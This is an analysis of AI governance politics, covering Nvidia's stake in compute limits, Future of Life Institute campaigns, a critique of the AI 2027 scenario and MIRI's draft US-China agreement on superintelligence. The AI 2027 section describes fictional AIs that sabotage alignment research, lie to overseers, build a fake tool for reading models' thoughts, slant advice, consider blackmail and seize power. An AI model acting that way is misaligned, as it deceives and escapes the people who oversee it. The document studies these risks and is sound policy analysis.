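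*Keep the Future Human* notes that AI hardware is a fairly small part of most suppliers' business, and names Nvidia as the main exception. Nvidia's data-centre division, which sells its AI chips, brought in 88% of the company's revenue in the financial year ending January 2025 and about 90% in the quarter ending October 2025, or $51.2 billion of $57 billion. Other suppliers are becoming more dependent on AI hardware too. TSMC said that AI accelerators made up close to 15% of its revenue in 2024 and that it expected sales of them to double in 2025.

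A training cap limits the size of a single run but leaves companies free to buy as many chips as they like. They would still need huge numbers of chips to run their models, so the cap alone might cost Nvidia little. Remote permission is a bigger threat to its sales, because foreign customers may not want chips that Washington can switch off. In the summer of 2025, members of Congress were proposing location checks for exported chips, and Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained backdoors. Nvidia responded publicly in August that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors. Weeks earlier, its chief executive had persuaded President Trump to let it sell the H20 chip in China again. Aguirre needs Nvidia's help most, but Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to refuse and direct access to the president.

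### The appeal to start-ups and investors

Aguirre also tries to win over part of the industry. He finds it "frankly baffling" that a venture capitalist would want to allow runaway progress to superintelligence, since such systems would "eat all of the startups as a snack". Under his plan, there would still be an enormous market for "tool AI", which stays under human control and doesn't combine all three dangerous properties. Companies that could no longer make models bigger would invest in making smaller ones better and more specialised, which he thinks would leave start-ups at least as much room as they have now.

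The best-known investors have not taken Aguirre's side. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm backs hundreds of start-ups, are major donors to Leading the Future. Their donations can make financial sense even if Aguirre is right about where the race leads. Their firm has also invested in leading developers, including OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which was founded to build superintelligence. Venture funds usually make most of their money from a few huge successes, so one lab that takes over many markets may be worth more to them than a hundred healthy small companies. They can also sell their shares long before the start-ups disappear.

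Many start-ups also need the labs' next models. Aguirre quotes Y Combinator, a leading investor in young companies, which wants founders to build agents that "automate the work entirely". A founder waiting for a model good enough to replace an accountant will see a cap on capability as a limit on what the business can do. Investors who fear superintelligence may still expect someone else to fund it if they don't, in which case holding back would lose them money without changing the outcome.

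The leading developers may be easier to divide than the investors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has called for companies to coordinate on slowing frontier AI development. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits on their models and exceed each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed this proposal on Anthropic's behalf, with reservations about the proposed measure.

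These companies clearly don't fight every limit, but each lab would adopt Pachocki's limits for itself, so the proposal doesn't contradict Aguirre's complaint that companies like regulation in general but dislike each actual law. The proposal could still help a legislature, because a company that has publicly promised to respect a limit will find it awkward to lobby against a law imposing the same limit.

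### Pressure from outside Washington

By March 2026 Aguirre no longer expected much from the US government. He told Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, that it was the only entity apart from humanity as a whole that could have meaningfully controlled the companies. "Now that it's backing them and wants to keep them unrestrained", he said, the only real threat to them was other companies. Under such a government, his example implementation would fail at its first step, a request from the executive branch.

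Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, was already trying to build pressure from outside. In January 2026 it brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to New Orleans to agree on principles for AI, and deliberately invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests had come to dominate other AI events because of their size and money. Steve Bannon, a large teachers' union, a left-wing Democratic group and an association of Christian leaders all signed the resulting declaration. Unions and churches already have members, staff and contacts among lawmakers, so a coalition of them avoids much of the difficulty Olson described in organising a large public from nothing.

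The institute has far less money than its opponents. Its advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, started in February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina with a budget of up to $8 million. Hardin presents it as an answer to "Big Tech anti-regulation PACs", but the largest of those networks said it had raised more than 17 times that amount by April. As a charity, the institute also can't legally campaign for or against candidates, so it can't threaten a lawmaker with defeat as the industry's super PACs can.

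Public opinion may make up for some of this. In Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters, more than eight in ten wanted AI companies held accountable for harms. That is encouraging for a liability bill, but respondents were choosing between pairs of opposing statements, and many who want accountability may never have thought about strict or joint liability.

In September 2026, during a UN meeting at which President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called on every country to act immediately. He listed licensing first, required both before development and before release. He then called for liability, including criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and for a halt to the most dangerous work, particularly AI that improves itself. He no longer presents liability as an interim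 measure until licensing is in place.

The last item on the list, which is new, is that countries should bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from their markets. The European Union or Britain could do this without Washington's consent, and a company that lost both markets would lose a lot of revenue. But businesses there would lose access to some of the best models and would probably lobby their governments to let the companies back in.

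## AI 2027: a government that depends on the company it oversees

By March 2026, Anthony Aguirre had given up on the US government as a check on AI companies because it was backing them. A year earlier, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had imagined how such an alliance might form. The forecast follows OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for whichever American lab is ahead, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the story, the US government could stop OpenBrain but seldom wants to. It needs the company's models to stay ahead of China, and most of what it knows about them comes from the company.

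### Contracts, briefings and clearances

In the AI 2027 scenario, the Department of Defense quietly hires OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research. In January 2027 the company decides not to release its new model, Agent-2. About 250 people know what the model can do, not counting Chinese spies, and 50 of them are government officials. Of these officials, 15 are from the White House, five are from the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, and none are from Congress.

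OpenBrain briefs the executive branch in February because that branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now" and would be displeased to find out another way. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. The White House can also do the company favours, such as overriding state laws or slowing its competitors. When someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, the president defers to advisers from the tech industry, who warn against killing "the goose that lays the golden eggs". The government only adds security requirements to its contract with OpenBrain. China still steals Agent-2, and military and intelligence staff then join the company's security team.

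By May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathise with AI safety, because it fears that this last group might become whistleblowers. Security measures meant to stop spies therefore also remove the employees most likely to warn the government. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the British AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so Britain learns nothing about models used only inside it.

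In July the trailing American companies push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because the president already supports OpenBrain. In August the president asks whether the AIs are on America's side. OpenBrain replies that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient.

### The leaked memo and the committee

By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The team wants to suspend it. The company's leaders are open to this, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

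In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, many legislators call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI the country's most important problem. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after employees protest. Instead it expands the contract to create an Oversight Committee.

AI 2027 describes a joint management committee on which "several government employees" sit alongside company leaders. It doesn't give the number of seats on each side, but the votes add up to ten. If officials hold five seats or fewer, they can't win a vote to slow down without support from at least one company leader. The officials also have reasons to continue. The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario notes that the OpenBrain leaders and senior defence officials who make the decision "stand to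 lose a lot of power" if they slow the research.

Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the lead over China. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The proposal dilutes the requested halt, although no legislature is involved. The story then splits into two storylines.

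| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| Agent-4 | Secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 | Loses its shared memory; OpenBrain shuts it down after catching it lying |
| Deal with China | The president rejects a Chinese offer of a pause | The president decides to race; the two sides' AIs later negotiate a treaty |
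| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Who ends up with power | AIs, which kill almost everyone in 2030 | The members of the Oversight Committee |

### Why the committee slows down

*AI 2027* attributes the slowdown vote to immense public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. But the public is just as angry before the race vote, and the members have heard the same briefing. The government depends on OpenBrain equally in both endings. If the same ten people vote in each, two of them vote differently, and the story doesn't explain why.

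This is partly because of how the team wrote the scenario. They wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They don't endorse many of the choices in either ending, though they think slowing down is the better choice. So the slowdown ending shows what a split committee could do if it split the right way, but it is weak evidence that a real committee would split that way.

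The vote also delays superintelligence by only four months compared with the race ending, but it lets OpenBrain bring in several dozen outside researchers, who help catch Agent-4 lying. Congress issues subpoenas, but the only legislation it passes provides some payments for displaced workers.

### Officials who take advice from an AI

In the race ending, AI gradually takes over OpenBrain's role as the government's main source of information. Agent-5 identifies what evidence would make the committee stop and prevents it from appearing. It builds a fake tool for reading AI models' thoughts, which works in every test but wrongly reports that the model's intentions are harmless. By December 2027, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day.

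Agent-5 slants its advice and trades favours, for instance by telling one politician what a senator wants in return for support. It might also blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only if it is sure it won't get caught. In 2028 it persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both governments respond by giving their AIs more control over weapons and factories.

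Kokotajlo and colleagues say that Agent-5 persuades officials through "ordinary lobbying", and that the plot would still work if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is reasonable because the officials already want to believe that the AI is safe. But the forecast therefore relies heavily on officials and the company wanting the same thing from the start.

Officials in the slowdown ending depend on AI almost as much. The president asks Safer-3, a later and better-aligned model, for geopolitical advice, and OpenBrain's chief executive consults it on most decisions. The outcome is better mainly because Safer-3 is honest.

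### Lobbying, information and the race with China

Human lobbyists hardly appear in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's rivals make the clearest corporate attempt to influence regulation, and they want more of it. Nobody funds a campaign or threatens to move abroad. The investor Marc Andreessen appears in a note as a "billionaire lobbyist", but only as the source of the slogan "We win, they lose", which becomes the name of the president's strategy towards China. OpenBrain gets what it wants in February because people from its industry are already advising the president.

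Control of information matters much more. It explains why officials learn so late that Agent-4 might be dangerous, and why Congress plays almost no part until October. The leak briefly breaks that control, and subpoenas and a committee follow within weeks.

The race with China drives the plot more than anything else, because it is the reason for continuing at nearly every turn. In September it keeps OpenBrain's leaders from suspending Agent-4 on their own, and in October it is half the case against slowing down. In November, China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the company's leaders ask the president why America should stop while it is winning. Even in the slowdown ending, some researchers beg for more time in April 2028 and don't get it because DeepCent is close behind. OpenBrain benefits from the fear of losing to China without having to create it. Its influence is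 mostly structural power, strengthened by what it leaves out of its briefings.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which the government might also use to push companies into Aschenbrenner's project, dates from 1950, during the Korean War. Among other things, it lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before other orders. In *AI 2027* the act first matters in late 2026, when OpenBrain's Pentagon contract gets a DX rating, the highest priority under the act. In August 2027 the White House draws up a plan to use the act to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain.

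In the slowdown ending, the president carries out a version of this plan. He uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. This goes much further than the act's power to tell suppliers whose orders to fill first. The original act also let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. The Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, though he had not relied on the act.

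Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that taking the data centres against the owners' will would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". In their story, the rivals' leaders agree not to sue and accept token payments in return for joining the merged project. This closely resembles the "voluntary" merger that Aschenbrenner predicted. This part of the story leaves out shareholders, who would be giving up very valuable assets for almost nothing and could sue even if their chief executives had agreed.

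The government's most forceful act against AI companies thus depends on their leaders' consent and makes the largest company stronger. It shows that the state can coerce firms that are losing the race, which is much easier than coercing the company it relies on.

### Power after the merger

After the merger, the Oversight Committee has five to ten tech executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules. All members can read one another's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest.

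People outside the committee have no such protection. In May 2028, the government releases a superhuman model to the public without revealing that the model has instructions to improve public sentiment around AI. In that year's election, the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and wins the election. The committee has given both parties equal access to AI advice, partly out of idealism and partly to keep members from leaking what it is doing.

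Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee later gives up its power. Congress could do little against a committee that controlled every AI in the government, industry and the military, but Congress could regain influence if the members were divided. The last check is therefore the same as in October 2027, disagreement among insiders and the chance that one of them will talk. It may be weaker by then, because an AI can tell the members which plans for keeping power are likely to work.

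### What would make a warning count

In the scenario, officials learn about Agent-4's behaviour only because an employee breaks the rules. To learn of it earlier, the government would need its own inspectors with access to the company's internal models and safety team. The outside evaluators see only Agent-3-mini, a smaller model meant for sale, a week before its release.

California has since created a partial alternative. Under SB 53, developers must report cases where a model deceives them to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. These reports go to the state, so they don't depend on the president's goodwill. But the company first decides whether an incident qualifies, and OpenBrain would probably argue that its evidence was inconclusive.

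Better information might still not change the decision. In an invented example, an official considers an AI takeover and Chinese dominance equally bad, and believes that slowing down would make Chinese dominance 30 percentage points more likely. Slowing down would then be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of a takeover by more than 30 points. The official estimates a reduction of 5 points after OpenBrain's briefings and 25 after reading the memo, so neither is enough. If a verified agreement with China meant that slowing down made Chinese dominance only 10 points more likely, the official would vote to slow down after reading the memo, but not after the briefings alone.

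So officials would need an independent source of warnings and a way to slow down without losing to China. Axios reports that the team's July 2026 advice focuses on the second need and recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Someone would also need the authority to act on a warning, preferably someone who wouldn't lose power by doing so.

### Criticism of the politics

Much of the criticism of the scenario's politics is that its government is too competent. Max Harms objected that it assumes a basically sane and predictable AI policy from the Trump administration. The AI Futures Project replied in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that the administration had recently stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which suggested it could take good advice on AI. Nvidia later got that decision reversed, so the example now supports Harms. It also shows a company changing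 policy by lobbying directly, which OpenBrain never needs to do in the scenario.

In an online discussion titled *AGI probably not 2027*, a reader found AI 2027 oddly flattering to Trump and Vance. One of the scenario's writers answered that even the slowdown ending was meant to show a bumbling government "being captured and bowled over by corporate lobbyists and CEOs". The reader accepted that it showed some capture and incompetence but still found the executive branch's foresight implausible. The scenario gives some support to both views, since the president's advisers protect OpenBrain but the same White House plans for rogue AI and arms control months before the leak. Chief executives and advisers do most of the capturing, and few lobbyists appear.

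SE Gyges reads the forced merger as a variation on an OpenAI business plan, in which the government liquidates a company's competitors and lets the company absorb their staff and hardware. A commenter quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* replied that researchers from the other projects would probably join OpenBrain's. That doesn't answer the complaint, since gaining those researchers is part of why the deal favours OpenBrain. But a forecast can describe an outcome that benefits one company without recommending it.

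Anton Leicht also objected that labs must keep releasing successful products to justify the investment they need, which would make it harder to hide their progress. The AI Futures Project expects private demonstrations to keep investors funding the labs for the year or so that an intelligence explosion would take. Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, would let the committee lock its shared memory without fighting back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be poor at corporate politics, or that the committee might decide out of its sight. He also acknowledged that readers could treat the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

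### Company and state in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has been partly right about 2026. In its current web version, the Defense Department is "significantly" expanding its work with OpenBrain by the end of the year, and the real Pentagon has signed agreements with several AI companies. The White House has also tried to override state AI laws, which is one of the favours OpenBrain hopes for in the scenario.

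Other parts of the relationship have been much more public than in the story. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought in court over the terms for military use of the company's models. AI companies and investors spent heavily on the midterm elections, which *AI 2027* doesn't foresee, and voters rejected data centres in dozens of ballot measures. In the scenario, the main sign of public opposition in 2026 is a protest by 10,000 people in Washington. Timing may explain some of the mismatch, since in July 2025 the team pushed back its median date for fully automated coding by a year and a half.

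The biggest difference between the AI 2027 scenario and reality is the number of suppliers. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and because its AIs speed up its own research, that lead soon makes it irreplaceable. The real Pentagon can still choose between suppliers, but it would lose that option if one lab automated its research first and got far ahead of the others.

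## MIRI's draft agreement: states as the parties, companies as the regulated

In *AI 2027*, American officials hesitate to stop the leading lab mostly because they fear China would overtake it. Under the draft agreement that Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI published in November 2025, both countries would stop together. Scher and colleagues explain in detail how the two governments could check up on each other, but say much less about the companies those governments would restrict.

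### What the agreement would do

Only states can join, and each becomes responsible for keeping its own companies from developing superintelligence. The main rules are these:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or give an existing model further training that uses more than 10^23. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must show their code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve in writing.
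- Owners must keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025) at a declared site that inspectors can monitor. A cluster of 16 would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.
- States must ban or supervise research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The same goes for work on faster or more efficient AI chips.
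- Factories may make AI chips only if inspectors can track them.

An Executive Council sets policy and adopts the budget. At first its only members are the United States and China, and both must agree to every decision. Below the council, a technical body under a Director-General coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the limits, but either council member can veto its decisions. The council members pay for this body, so it wouldn't depend on fees from companies, whereas ControlAI's proposed regulator might.

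### How industry appears in the text

In a list of drawbacks, Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets", but they don't estimate the costs. Their paper doesn't mention lobbying or regulatory capture. Neither does MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, nor *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the related treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

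The opponents Scher and colleagues worry about are mainly states that stay outside the agreement or join it and cheat. They also answer about ten objections, such as that a short pause would be enough or that the plan would help authoritarian governments. None of these objections is about companies that might persuade a government not to sign. They write that the United States and China are not yet worried enough to halt AI development, and that leaders would act if they understood the risk. In the July 2026 conference version, they still say that the political will does not exist. When they announced the original paper, they promised follow-up posts on cheating, authoritarianism and several other subjects, but none on industry.

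Two passages come close to discussing industry opposition. Scher and colleagues say that their amendment procedure resists "short-term pressures to relax thresholds", but they don't say who would apply the pressure. The notes to the book's treaty raise the possibility that states might not trust an international agency to be independent, but the concern is influence from its most powerful member states.

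In a talk on an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said more directly that AI differs from nuclear weapons in that governments own the weapons, whereas private companies do most of the work on AI. Scher expected most companies to obey a law requiring them to report their chips, and hoped that whistleblowers would expose those that didn't. That is reasonable once such a law exists, but it doesn't cover what companies would do to keep the law from passing.

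Treaties set out governments' obligations to one another, so lobbyists would not belong in the articles themselves. But the long discussion of objections would have been a good place to cover them.

### What companies would keep and lose

Several provisions would make the agreement easier for companies to accept, whether or not Scher and colleagues intended this. Owners keep their chips. Large data centres can stay where they are, and companies can keep using them to run existing models. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a larger site but could still use them remotely. Developers of self-driving cars, medical software and other specialised AI can keep improving their products.

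A freeze might even help the leading labs at first. They would still own the best models and would no longer have to pay for training the next ones, while a newcomer limited to 10^24 FLOP would struggle to catch up. George Stigler thought industries seek this kind of advantage from regulation. But investors have paid for growth, and Anthropic's target valuation of about $1.4 trillion presumably depends on much better models than today's, which the agreement would forbid the company to build.

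Nvidia would also gain from the agreement. It has lobbied hard to sell chips in China, and chip sales between member states would be approved by default. But it would lose the freedom to design faster chips, and the council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Nvidia makes its money by replacing each generation of chips with a better one, so it would probably oppose the agreement strongly. The technical body could also require that the council be able to switch chips off remotely, an idea Nvidia has publicly rejected.

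The permission to run existing models may not last. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could do little by themselves to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warn that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments will also have to control how people use it. Models have improved a great deal since then. If the agreement took effect now, governments might have to restrict products that companies already sell, and companies would then have far less reason to accept the agreement.

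### What compensation might cost

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to monitored sites. They write that the US government might use the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, under which it can take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. They don't say how much this would cost.

Nobody publishes a full count of AI chips, so any estimate depends on assumptions. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents and 72% of them are in the United States, the country has 28.8 million. The 40 million figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and 72% is the share Bogaart and colleagues give for compute delivered since 2022. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, each H100-equivalent is worth $31,250. Half that price may be more realistic, because chips lose value quickly and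 newer ones offer more computing power per dollar.

| What the US government pays for | At $31,250 each | At half that price |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip | $900 billion | $450 billion |
| A 30% loss of value on every chip | $270 billion | $135 billion |
| Only clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents, assumed to be 5% of the stock | $45 billion | $22.5 billion |

Buying every chip at the higher price would cost roughly as much as a year of US defence spending. The actual cost would probably be much lower. Letting companies run existing models would reduce their losses. It would also weaken their legal claims, because American courts don't usually treat a regulation as a taking if the owner can still put the property to valuable use.

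The strongest opponents would also receive little of the money. Scher and colleagues rate compensation as very useful for collecting clusters of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, but don't list it among the tools for the largest data centres. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so payments for those chips would go to the cloud companies that own them, and the labs would receive nothing for the models they could no longer build.

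### From a signature to American law

None of the agreement's fifteen articles deals with ratification. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, companies that wanted to stop the treaty would need only 34 senators to oppose it. By comparison, AI super PACs spent money on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms. An introduction to the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says ratification "might not be so hard" once the world is more aware of the danger.

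A president could try to avoid the two-thirds vote. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by ordinary majorities. Presidents also make some international commitments alone, but those are easier to undo. President Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump left it in 2018.

Even after ratification, Congress would have to pass laws that bind companies, which would give lobbyists a second chance. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for such laws, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and the Clean Air Act amendments that carried out the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly CFCs. The main American chemical trade association supported the weapons treaty. CFC makers resisted regulation for years before they began to support it in 1986, partly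 because they expected to sell substitutes.

Neither industry stood to lose its main business. In the 2025 talk, Scher put the CFC market at about $10 billion around the time of the protocol and compared it with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Comparing annual sales is fairer. Nvidia sold $57 billion in the quarter ending October 2025, a rate of $228 billion a year, which is about 23 times the CFC market before adjusting for inflation.

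The chemical weapons case is discouraging even though the industry supported the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, so it would have failed if eight of its supporters had voted no. Congress took another 18 months to pass the implementing law, which allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. International inspectors first visited ordinary American chemical plants in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. By comparison, MIRI's agreement would give states 120 days to declare all their large clusters.

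### What one government can block

Once the limits were in force, companies would want governments to loosen them. One government captured by industry couldn't loosen them alone, because any amendment needs the approval of both council members, and either can veto a change to the thresholds. This is strong protection while the two governments disagree. But both countries have ambitious AI companies, and if both governments wanted a higher limit, they could adopt one without any other member state's consent.

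The same vetoes make the limits hard to tighten. If the Director-General sees a security risk, the technical body can lower a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both council members approve it.

Suppose the agreement starts with the limit of 10^24 FLOP, and algorithms keep improving at the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, so that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Each year the technical body proposes a lower limit, and the US government, under pressure from its companies, refuses. After three years, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP can achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. After a little over six years, it can achieve what would have taken 10^27 FLOP, which is Aguirre's cap.

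Scher and colleagues intend the research ban to prevent this. The threefold rate comes from years in which anyone could work on better algorithms, and a ban that most researchers obeyed would probably slow it a lot. But the ban and the threshold could fail together, because a government that refused to lower the threshold could also veto additions to the list of restricted research, and it would run the domestic agency that punishes violations. Scher described verification of the research ban as a weak point of the plan. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture behind today's language models cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

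A captured government could damage the agreement without changing its limits, by refusing to agree to a budget or a new Director-General. The United States did something similar at the World Trade Organization by blocking appointments to the appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear appeals.

The treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a larger council and different voting rules.

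| Decision | Scher and colleagues' agreement | The book's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the council | United States and China at first | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Both members | Majority |
| Exempting an activity from the training limits | Technical body, unless a member vetoes | Two-thirds majority |
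| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Both members | Majority |
| Amending the main text | Both members | No member state objects |
| Approving a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both countries | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval unless it asks for more time |

Under the book's rules, the US government couldn't block a lower threshold by itself. That makes the treaty harder for American companies to weaken once it is in force, but also harder to ratify. Opponents could tell senators that foreign governments could tighten the limits on American companies over US objections.

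### Carve-outs

Exemptions are the easiest way to loosen MIRI's agreement. The technical body may exempt work on medical technology, driverless cars, safety testing and anything else its Director-General considers safe. An exempt project may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. An exemption needs no vote and stands unless a council member vetoes it.

In an invented example, a company called Fenwick applies to train a medical model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. To help doctors and drug researchers, the model has to read scientific papers, write software, plan experiments and learn from the results. All of these abilities are also useful for AI research. Fenwick supplies most of the evidence that the model is safe, and patient groups support the application. China might veto the application, but a Chinese company has applied for its own exemption, and each government lets the other's project through.

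Scher and colleagues have good reason to include exemptions, since the agreement would otherwise block useful medical work and provoke more opposition. The two-thirds vote in the book's treaty is a better safeguard because it requires several governments to defend each exemption. A limit on the total computation for exempt projects would also help, but neither text has one.

### Inspectors from the other side

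The article on research gives each state a domestic agency to advise researchers and impose penalties. It has no rules on who pays for the agency, whom it may hire or whether politicians can dismiss its head. On paper, companies could capture this agency as easily as one set up under a purely national plan.

However, others besides the agency would also watch the companies. Chinese inspectors in American data centres could refuse to approve a training run that their American colleagues had accepted. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, and both may place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues devised these measures to catch states that cheat, but the measures would also catch a company that had won over its own regulator.

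The draft agreement protects whistleblowers more strongly than any other plan considered so far. Confidentiality agreements can't prevent them from reporting violations, and member states must offer them asylum. Under these rules, the OpenBrain employee who leaked the safety memo in *AI 2027* could have taken it to an international body instead. Employees could also report to another member state, although relying on that clause could be risky for an American who took a company's secrets to Beijing.

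The protection has gaps where the US government has to cooperate. Both council members must consent to a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site, so the US could veto one on its own territory. Both must also agree to any finding that a state has broken the agreement, and no clause excludes the accused state from that decision. Sensitive facilities may also admit foreign inspectors less often. Leading AI companies now supply the US military's classified systems, and they could argue that their data centres qualify as sensitive.

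Even if the council were deadlocked, China could act alone. Any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force to stop it. This would give a US president a serious reason not to ignore violations by American companies. But a Chinese attack on an American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so companies might reasonably doubt that China would launch one.

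### Leaving the agreement

The agreement has no end date, but a state may withdraw with twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In the United States, the president could make that decision alone. Presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, as President Trump did in 2019 with a treaty on medium-range missiles. A halt lasting decades would have to stay in force through many presidential elections.

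A withdrawing state must give up all its covered chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues included this rule so that no state could leave and then race ahead. The rule also gives companies a reason to oppose withdrawal, because a government that obeyed it would destroy or hand over their most valuable equipment. Cloud companies that profited from existing models might prefer a weak agreement to none.

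The rule would be less useful against an alliance of state and firms. A president who withdrew from the agreement to build superintelligence would have little reason to surrender the chips needed to do it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft. Such switches would make withdrawal much less attractive to companies, but they would also make the agreement harder to ratify, since senators would have to let China disable American data centres.

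### MIRI's answers to political objections

The *Summary* addresses the objection that states lack the political will for such an agreement. MIRI replies that political will for a policy is often lacking "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis, popular pressure or better-informed policymakers could change that. Another page on the book's website, *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, suggests why policymakers are not worried enough. It describes frequent meetings in Washington with policymakers who believe that the companies have their AIs under control. Explaining the danger should help if the problem is a mistaken belief, but the companies are among officials' main sources of information about AI and have a reason to keep sounding reassuring.

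*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, also on the book's website, gives the most direct reply on company power. It argues that a plan that fails because Sam Altman or the head of Google refuses "is no plan at all". This is right about who should have the final say, and it shows that MIRI expects companies to object, but it doesn't explain how a government that relies on those companies would come to overrule them.

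MIRI also describes a gradual route to the agreement. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips, sharing limited information and promising not to use AI to attack targets such as power grids. They would then notify each other of large training runs, test ways of checking compliance and negotiate binding limits. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The book's treaty comes with advice against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation is already too dangerous.

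Companies would have less reason to fight the first steps than a ban, but they would get years of warning before the binding limits took effect. Scher and colleagues recommend that the US government use the time before an agreement to set up its own team for testing AI models and to locate the chips. The team would also track the direction of AI development and plan how to reduce the risks before models reached certain milestones. That could make officials less dependent on companies' accounts of how dangerous their models are.

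## AI 2040: Plan A: a deal with China as the way past domestic resistance

Plan A, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, would have the United States and China slow AI development together, whereas MIRI wants them to stop it. Companies would keep building and selling better models until the mid-2030s, which gives the industry far more than MIRI would. But Plan A would also make almost all AI research public, including methods that MIRI's draft would show only to inspectors.

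### From the 2028 election to 2040

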